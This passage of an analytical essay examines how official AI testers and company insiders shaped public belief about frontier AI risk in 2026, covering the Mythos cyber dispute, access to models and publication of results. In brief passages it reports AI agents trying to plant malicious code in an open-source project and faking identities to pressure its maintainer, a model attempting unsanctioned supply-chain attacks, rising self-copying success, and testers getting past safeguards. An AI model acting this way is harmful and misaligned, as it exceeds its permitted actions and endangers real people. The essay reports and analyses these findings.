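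Epoch AI also distinguished finding flaws in software from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two abilities that both sides had tended to treat as one.

For the second ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this capable would have arrived in about November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that the jump was real and large.

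It was less sure about finding flaws, even though the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing had paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, which is close to what LeCun had argued. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at this than earlier tools.

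Newport's description of "incremental progress" fits the evidence on finding flaws fairly well, but the evidence on exploiting them fits Anthropic's claim of a "leap".

Epoch AI's review is not fully independent of AISI or Anthropic, because AISI's network simulations and one of Anthropic's own benchmarks were among the four tests that contributed most to the model's lead. Still, the review shows how an official test can matter without settling a dispute by itself. AISI supplied results that a third party could combine with others, including results for rival companies' models on the same tasks.

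### Whom the official test persuaded

People interpreted the April results in opposite ways. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI's independent analysis backed up Anthropic's claims. McCann's (2026) article for the trade site UC Today, *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, presented the British government as the judge in its headline and concluded that AISI had stopped short of declaring a breakthrough.

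Both had grounds for this, because AISI called the model "a step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Willison's version follows AISI's text less closely, because he was writing about identifying vulnerabilities, while AISI's simulations mostly tested the ability to carry out an attack.

Some people moved towards the middle. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on reducing large risks, helped raise the alarm with a video a few days after the announcement. He later answered critics in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, where he put himself at "50/50" on whether the claims had been exaggerated.

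Marcus did not change his view. In June Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, and in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* Marcus described a routine of "scare, hype, release" that he traced back to 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. Several of the people involved later founded Anthropic. No result from AISI could have answered him, because his complaint was about Anthropic's motives, and a company can exploit a model's danger for publicity even when the danger is real.

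The later release is also weaker evidence of bad faith than Marcus suggests. Other companies' models had improved in the meantime, so holding Mythos back protected people less than it had in April. That is a plausible reason for releasing it, but also a convenient excuse, because the same will nearly always be true a few months after any company withholds a model.

The test didn't settle what should happen next, either. A few days after the results, Schneier and Lie (2026) argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that society should not leave such technology to "the internal judgment of its creators". Their objection is stronger if Anthropic was telling the truth. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments did agree during the dispute that they needed independent verification.

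In the United States, the company's claim may have had more political effect than the British test. In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, Alberto calls Mythos Preview the true catalyst for the Trump administration's plan to review new models before release, which the administration adopted after opposing such oversight for a year. He also cites Sacks's departure and growing public concern about AI, but offers no way to separate the effects of the three. If he is right, Anthropic influenced public debate partly by changing what a government was willing to say.

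Strong claims can also backfire on a company. An opinion piece, Semafor's *View*, blames part of Anthropic's June clash with the US government on how the company had advertised its safety testing for another model, Fable 5. Officials came to expect a locked-down product and were surprised when people got around its safeguards. The government then imposed export controls on some of the company's most advanced models.

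No pollster seems to have asked the public about Anthropic's claim or AISI's response at the time. Surveys on 10 April and a week later, asking whether people believed the claim, would have been an unusually good test of whether an official assessment changes public belief, because the claim was specific and AISI responded so quickly. The available evidence comes from specialists who write for a living, and their views are unlikely to represent those of the wider public.

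### The insiders' warnings of September 2026

Five months later, employees gave much stronger warnings. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before around 2030, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems do what their makers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Another current employee supported some of Coxon's claims, according to Fortune (2026).

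Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September. Views on X are a weak measure because they include people who scroll past and repeat views by the same person. Even so, probably no official assessment of AI has come near that number, given how few people download UN reports.

Hubinger's post immediately revived the charge of marketing. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took it as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon had anticipated this charge. In the longer version of his statement in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said it was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers soften their language in public and express more fear in private.

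He could offer some evidence that he was sincere. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore would not have made money from a plan to raise Anthropic's value, though he still had a financial interest through his OpenAI shares.

His departure is still subject to selection bias, because AI companies employ thousands of people and those who aren't worried don't announce that they are staying. Readers who see only the resignations will tend to overestimate how frightened the average employee is. Hubinger's reply helps a little because he still works at Anthropic, but he also chose a job that would appeal to someone worried about AI risk.

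Many readers took the statements to be stronger than they were. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone. Axios explains that researchers can use a figure like Hubinger's 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, while most people hear it as they would an engineer's estimate of the odds that a plane will crash.

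Even Newport, who had played down Mythos in April, reacted strongly. He had heard former employees say such things, but the replies from current employees shocked him more. He titled his article *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September about a newspaper report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham, the UN secretary-general and the head of the OECD to call for a treaty. He noted that some people were predicting the end of humanity and others were dismissing it all as marketing before a share sale, but his case for government action didn't depend on whether the insiders were right. "Either way, governments must now step in," he wrote.

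### Did the warnings make people use AI less?

The Opinium poll later that month seems to be the most direct evidence of the insiders' influence. LBC reported that almost a quarter of Britons, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, said such warnings had led them to stop using AI or use it less. Priya Minhas of Opinium said the conversation was "cutting through" and affecting behaviour as well as attitudes.

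To know that a warning made a person use AI less, someone would have to know how much that person would have used it without hearing the warning.

Many Britons were already limiting their use of AI before Coxon and Hubinger said anything. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (July 2026) puts the share doing so deliberately at 42%. Their reasons were mostly mundane. Tothemaonline's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of the same research, says that 29% cited privacy, security and compliance with rules, and 22% preferred to keep working the way they knew.

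The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the July group is large enough to include everyone in Opinium's quarter. Someone who cut back in the spring to keep her data from a company might hear Hubinger's warning in September, feel vindicated, and honestly tell a pollster that the warnings were a reason.

The reason people gave for using AI less is also slightly odd. Cutting back doesn't noticeably protect anyone from extinction, since one customer won't change what the companies build. It does protect a person's data, and YouGov found in October that privacy was one of Britons' main concerns about AI. Some people may have meant it as a boycott or come to like the product less. Others may have picked that reason because the question offered it.

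The poll also can't show whose warnings mattered. LBC mentions both Hubinger and King Charles, who is neither a company insider nor an official assessor. The King had told technology leaders at a summit in Ayrshire about the "existential dangers" of AI in the wrong hands.

Opinium could test how much the wording matters by asking only half its sample the original question. It would ask the other half just whether they had changed how much they use AI since August and, if so, why. If 24% of the first half blamed the warnings but only 5% of the second half mentioned them unprompted, the wording would probably account for most of the headline figure.

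Records of actual use would be better still, but they can also mislead. AI use probably rises in September, when students return to school and university, so steady use that month could hide a drop caused by the warnings.

### Do insiders move opinion more than governments?

Insiders clearly get more attention than officials. Their posts on X get more views, and the statement that researchers and executives signed in 2023 prompted far more Google searches about extinction than the Bletchley Park summit did. Insiders can also say things that officials can't, such as what executives admit in private, and can use plain words where AISI would write "remain highly uncertain".

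There is much less evidence that the attention changed what people think. The best comparison is the Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans before and after the September warnings, which found a rise in negative views small enough to be chance. Axios notes that Americans had already been growing more negative about AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres. In Britain too, the share of adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits had risen from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to Tothemaonline.

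Amodei denies that warnings by AI leaders are the main cause of the public's negative view of AI. In remarks from August that Willison (2026) reproduced, he calls that view a crisis of trust in companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since critics were blaming him for the industry's bad reputation. But his explanation fits the low opinion of AI companies in the YouGov poll that TechRadar reported.

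If Amodei is right, insiders may persuade people partly because they seem to be speaking against organisations the public already distrusts. Coxon was a former employee criticising two companies. If Anthropic's press office had published the same sentences, many of the same readers would presumably have dismissed them as advertising.

### Or do official tests decide which company claims people believe?

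The Mythos dispute gives this idea some support, at least among specialists. Before 13 April they could only accept or reject Anthropic's word, but afterwards they could argue about how to interpret a result that neither side disputed. The tobacco companies achieved roughly the opposite by keeping people in doubt about the evidence itself.

An arbiter of this kind can settle only claims that someone can test, and tests become less informative as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites every time, even under a tight computing limit, so the suite could no longer show how good the model was. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem across the field. AISI is building harder simulations with active defences. Until such tests exist for each new model, a company can make claims that no official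 body can confirm or reject.

Hubinger's figure is even harder to test. Testers can run a simulated attack many times and count how often a model finishes it, but they can't measure humanity's chance of surviving the next ten years that way. AISI could examine some of the beliefs behind his estimate, such as whether current methods for controlling AI would work on much more capable systems. Its directors wrote to Burnham in November that they had no reliable evidence the methods would be adequate. That is close to Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet, but it is more cautiously worded and includes no probability.

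The two kinds of influence may therefore depend on each other. Insiders can warn millions of people of a danger within a day, and a state evaluator can report which parts of the warning are accurate, usually later and to a much smaller audience. This works poorly for the largest claims, which reach the most people and which tests can do the least to settle. On the day of Hubinger's post, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model the week before, and that the government would keep its policy grounded in the evidence. In the statement, the spokesperson neither accepted nor disputed the 10% figure.

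## How independent are official assessments of the companies they assess?

AISI could judge the dispute over Mythos Preview because Anthropic had given it the model, though no law required it to. In September 2026 the company launched a newer version of Mythos without giving it to AISI, and the British public found out from a newspaper. An official body that depends on companies for access to their models can still be honest, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

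### What an evaluator needs from a developer

A state evaluator needs access to a model before its release. If it waits for the public version, the launch will already have shaped the news coverage, and users will already have access to any dangerous ability. The evaluator also needs the right version of the model. According to Epoch AI, AISI didn't have the right version when it first tested Mythos Preview.

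The evaluator then needs technical help. *Facilitate appropriate access to AI systems for evaluation*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, explains that testers may need the software that surrounds a model to run it normally. They may also need to know how the company makes decisions about design, testing and release. To measure abilities that a model's usual refusals would hide, testers may want a version without them, and only the developer can supply it.

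The evaluator and the company also have to agree on what the evaluator may disclose. Some secrecy protects the public. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* notes that The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot that AISI's testers had got to explain how to make anthrax. AISI shares the flaws it finds with the companies so that they can fix them, and publishing a working attack before then would help criminals. But secrecy also spares a company embarrassment, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more.

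### Voluntary agreements and a European law

AISI's access to companies' models goes back to June 2023, when Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to them. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that nobody knew exactly what the companies would share, and warned that they could gain influence over how Britain approached safety. AISI now has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The terms that matter most for its independence, such as whether a developer may delay or block the publication of a result, don't seem to be public.

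In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* raised concern that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. The MPs asked the next government to name any that refused and publish their reasons. In January 2025 the government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Companies could presumably still have refused access. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* found that Britain still had no legislation on frontier AI safety, and listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten gaps.

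The American centre also relies on voluntary agreements. It signed its first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AISI*. A more recent executive order set up a government framework for assessing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The framework is classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, so the public may learn even less from it than from AISI.

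Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can't end an investigation by cooperating less, so the Commission has less reason than AISI to be tactful.

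This kind of independence doesn't guarantee that the public will learn more. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and doesn't require the Commission to publish its evaluations. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when AISI does much of its work. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the material they used to train a model, but they write it themselves.

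### The model AISI didn't get

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI was not one of them. Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story, says British security officials feared the start of a trend. Some officials suspected the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI, but they had no confirmation.

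Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. It gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The British government said little more. LBC reported that when Ed Davey raised the matter in Parliament, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safe. The Cabinet Office pointed to AISI's test of another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, gave the plainest official answer in a letter to the chair of the business committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter, in which he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US" had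 access to Mythos 5.1.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That policy seems inconsistent with AISI's early access to Mythos Preview in April and to GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before, unless American agencies had finished testing those models first.

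The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. In the statement quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it was unclear whether AISI had ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the access would last, he said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

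Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by then, and the public might not have known that anything was missing without the leak to the Financial Times. AISI's blog has no post about it.

### Which results the public sees

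The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives "publicly accountable evaluations" as one reason for founding the institute, now the AI Security Institute. By 26 October 2026, the institute's blog had six posts that each reported tests of a single named model.

| Published | Model | Developer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | Strong at biology and engineering tasks; testers got round its safeguards |
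| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Roughly level with an earlier OpenAI model |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | First to finish a simulated attack on a whole network |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Second to finish one |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Behind the leading American models at cyber tasks |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models |

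AISI had tested over 30 models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and no newer total seems to be public. Only the first two posts in the table existed then, so fewer than one in 15 of those models had its own post. A November 2025 post named three more Claude models that AISI had tested for misalignment, which brings the share named to just under one in six. Four of the six single-model posts date from 2026, so naming has become more common, but outsiders can't work out the current share without knowing how many models AISI has tested this year.

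AISI has reported other results without names or as averages. Raconteur describes tests of 22 anonymised models in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get round the safeguards, and every model proved vulnerable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined results from two years of tests, reported that success rates on tests of whether models could copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The report shows readers how the technology is developing without identifying whose model is the most advanced.

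Leaving out companies' names hides less when a finding applies to every model. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and it has tested Google's Gemini, so Gemini must have had some. Readers still can't tell how hard those vulnerabilities were to find. The New York Times reported that AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in the spring of 2026.

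Five of the six posts are about models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and none is about a Google model. That may simply reflect which launches caused the most concern, or which companies agreed to be named. AISI is freest to publish about open-weight models, because anyone can download them and it needs nobody's permission to test them, but their developers also have the least to offer AISI. It has published comparisons that name two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

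Governments may also publish their results weeks after a model's release, even if they tested it beforehand. AISI's report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four weeks after the model did. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September but didn't post about it until 28 September, and that post described a new evaluation. Until then, people deciding whether to trust GPT-6 Astra had to rely mainly on what OpenAI chose to publish.

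### Bad news that AISI published anyway

The September post on GPT-6 Astra is also good evidence that AISI doesn't suppress everything its partners would dislike. AISI found that the model attempted supply-chain attacks without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software the target uses. AISI published the finding four days after the Politico report, when it had most reason to please OpenAI.

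In August AISI had disclosed a worse incident. During a routine test, AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). The disclosure embarrassed AISI too, because its test had let the agents reach real people.

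Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than four weeks later without AISI testing it. The evidence suggests that this wasn't meant to punish AISI. Anthropic kept the model from every organisation outside the United States, and OpenAI, whose models were involved in the same incident, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. Still, the few unwelcome findings AISI has published don't show how many others it has withheld.

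Developers also benefit from the arrangement, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge in their system cards. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and "actually strengthen their system with us". This gives AISI some bargaining power, because a company that denies it access loses free testing by people who have found flaws in every model they have tried.

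In October, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told MPs that the company could pause a model's training or release in response to a serious warning, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. TVN24 also reported that Lord Booth Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if AISI or an intelligence agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. The companies would presumably decide what counts as convincing, and they can't always switch off a model that another firm hosts. There seems to be no public case of AISI and a developer interpreting the same results differently, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action if they disagree.

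### Would the proposed reforms convince a sceptic?

A reader who thinks AISI exaggerates dangers to justify its budget won't trust it more if Parliament gives it power over companies. The reforms could only help with the opposite suspicion, that AISI goes easy on companies to keep its access.

#### A legal right to test models

Suppose a reader with that suspicion thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. She expects AISI to report no serious problem with 90% of safe models and, because it wants to keep its access, with 60% of dangerous ones. A clean report should lower her estimate only to 14%. If a law guaranteed access, she might expect AISI to clear only 20% of dangerous models, the ones whose dangers its testers missed. A clean report would then lower her estimate to 5%. A warning would raise it to 67%, compared with 50% without the law. The difference isn't larger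 because she would already take seriously a warning from a body she considers too lenient.

Judging by these invented figures, legal access would probably strengthen AISI's reassurances the most. Several bodies want such access, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group. In July it called for a regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Narayan told Reuters in August that the government would consider making pre-release tests compulsory if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

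A British law requiring testing would have helped less in September than one might expect, because the companies are American and their own government had asked them to hold the models back. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer caught between the two governments might launch later there instead. Sceptics would then at least be able to see that the developer had refused.

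Legal power could also damage AISI's working relationships. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's status as a trusted, independent technical body. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the business committee proposes a separate regulator, which could demand independent checks of safety claims and delay a release while AISI supplied technical evidence. This would only partly solve the problem, because companies would know that whatever they showed AISI might reach the regulator, and they could become less open with both.

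#### A duty to publish

A duty to publish would address the suspicion more directly. The simplest version would require AISI to keep a public list of the models it had requested, those it had received and when, and those it had tested. The MPs who wanted to name uncooperative developers in 2024 were asking for part of this. With such a list, anyone could have seen in the first week of September that Mythos 5.1 was missing, without relying on a leak or on AISI's judgement.

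A fuller duty would require AISI to publish a result for every model on the list within, say, 30 days of the model's release. AISI could leave out dangerous details but would have to say that it had done so. It would need to commit to this before seeing any results, otherwise it could still choose which to release. Companies might stop volunteering models if they knew every bad result would be published under their name, so the fuller duty, unlike the simple list, would probably need a legal right of access to models.

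#### Separate funding

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it gets £66 million a year from the government, so it doesn't need the companies' money. Separate funding would mainly protect it from ministers. The case for separate funding is stronger in the United States, because the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the American centre's funding precarious. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* recommends that Congress establish a permanent testing agency in law, with adequate funding and well-paid, nonpartisan experts.

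Pay also affects independence from the companies. AISI pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so its testers could earn more at the firms whose models they test. A sceptic may doubt that testers would write harshly about a possible future employer. Better salaries, or a waiting period before testers could join a developer, would help more than a new source of funding. A levy on developers would raise money but make AISI look more dependent on them.

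#### Letting others repeat the tests

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private firms that check AI systems, using Inspect, the free testing software that AISI developed and several other national institutes already use. If AISI also published its tests, outsiders could check its results by repeating the tests once a model was on sale. It couldn't publish all of them, because some would help people build weapons and developers could train their models to pass the rest. Private firms would be even less independent than AISI if the developers they checked were paying them.

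## What happens when governments disagree, or have a stake in the answer?

Even if AISI became more independent of AI companies, it would depend just as much on the British government, which has its own AI policy and an industry to promote. Other governments have different policies, and some have their own testers. Every official assessment therefore comes from a particular government, which the reader may distrust, and another government's leader may be telling her the opposite.

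### Who else accepts the report?

Morris and Shin's formula assumes that everyone takes the public signal seriously. In the earlier example, an official whose own experience put an AI system's danger at 20 out of 100 acted as if it were about 53, because she expected everyone else to lean on a report that put it at 60. Suppose she now learns that only a share *s* of the people around her accept the report, and that the rest ignore it and go by their own experience. Working through the same reasoning gives the report a weight of

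w = α / (α + β(1 − r × s))

where α and β are again the precision of the report and of private experience, and r is how much people care about matching each other. With α = β = 1 and r = 0.8, the weight is 0.83 if everyone accepts the report but 0.63 if only half do. She then acts as if the danger were 45. She trusts the report as much as before, but it is a poorer guide to what other people will do. A more accurate report would restore some of the lost weight, and so would a messenger whom more people accept.

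When two governments contradict each other, each can make its own position common knowledge in its own country. A British MP can assume that her colleagues have heard the prime minister quote AISI on losing control of AI, while an American senator can assume that his colleagues have heard the president dismiss such fears. Either may privately doubt what their leader said but hesitate to be the only one acting on that doubt.

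### Britain and the United States in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. By 14 September, President Trump had pushed back three times in three days (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He called warnings that AI could destroy humanity a "HOAX" and said the government already had enough power over AI companies (MeriTalk, *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*). Eleven weeks later, Burnham read AISI's warning to MPs and asked for international guardrails.

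Burnham quoted people who run tests, and anyone can look up their letter, but he did not report a test result. Neither did Trump, who gave his own judgement, so Americans had little to assess it by except what they already thought of him.

His administration has acted as if some of the danger is real. In June he ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified way to measure advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that he and several technology leaders signed in September. The companies promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, commission outside audits, and send those audits to independent board committees.

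The two governments therefore disagree less about whether AI can be dangerous than Trump's posts suggest. They disagree more about what the public should hear. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal story, says the June halt on public reports by CAISI, the American testing centre now called CAISSI, was meant to last while agencies carried out Trump's order. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In April the White House had already removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, which Transformer links partly to hostility towards Anthropic.

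The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that such contradictions undermine trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. That is plausible for people who follow AI policy, but most Americans have probably never heard of the government centre and so have no trust in it to undermine.

In a September executive order, the administration also told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", saying the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* notes that scientists already use the word for AI that surpasses people at every conceivable task. An American who reads that nobody has a plan for controlling superintelligence could reasonably wonder if that means the chatbot on her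 phone. A warning that used the term would lack the shared symbols that Chwe thinks common knowledge requires.

### American reports on Chinese models

The American centre has published a lot about Chinese models, partly because Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. DeepSeek's models did worse on almost every benchmark. Using a common trick for getting round safeguards, testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

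Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But the report states that including models does not "assert their superiority over any other model", as MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted. That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the centre's summary, which says plainly that DeepSeek lags. Still, anyone who learned of the findings from Lutnick received them as an argument for buying American.

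In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Eric Hartford called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware. That objection doesn't undermine NIST's key findings, which concern how easily outsiders can misuse or hijack the models and don't allege backdoors or spyware. His charge of political motive is more convincing as a criticism of the choice of subject. Officials who study a rival's products under a political instruction can measure everything correctly and still give the public a lopsided picture.

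#### How the choice of tests matters

DeepSeek and the US government disagree about how far the company's V4 Pro model trails American ones, and the answer depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, puts it eight months behind. Both can be accurate, because V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at some tasks and fell far behind at others.

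| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The centre combined its results into one score per model, giving equal weight to five subjects. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. A different weighting would give a different gap. Three of the nine benchmarks were in mathematics, where V4 Pro did best, but mathematics counted for only a fifth of the score.

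The centre says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not later drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although the 2025 report had found DeepSeek more expensive. An office that only wanted to make Chinese AI look bad would be unlikely to publish that finding.

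Some readers still suspected a political motive. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said the centre "likely has its own political agenda" and contrasted its "widening gap" with the steady gap in an independent index. But in its written findings, NIST says that the American lead tends to be roughly eight months, not that it is widening. The Decoder seems to have taken the idea of a widening gap from the trend lines on a chart.

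#### When both governments test the same model

Agreement between governments with different interests is better evidence than either one's assurances. In July 2026 the US and UK governments both tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier, in February. A US government eager to announce American dominance would hardly have wanted to find so short a lag. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reaches the same result on short cyber tasks, though in simulated attacks on whole networks GLM-5.2 only matched an older model, from November 2025.

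However, the two institutes put the model in different categories. The American assessment compares the best Chinese models with the best American ones. AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, and concludes that the gap has narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. An American reader could take GLM-5.2 as news about a race with China, while a British reader could take it as a warning that criminals will soon have last winter's best hacking tools. The model's nationality matters less for that danger, because people can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too.

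The institutes also published a joint report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. Shen presents the result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI, so official findings about a rival can reassure people as well as alarm them.

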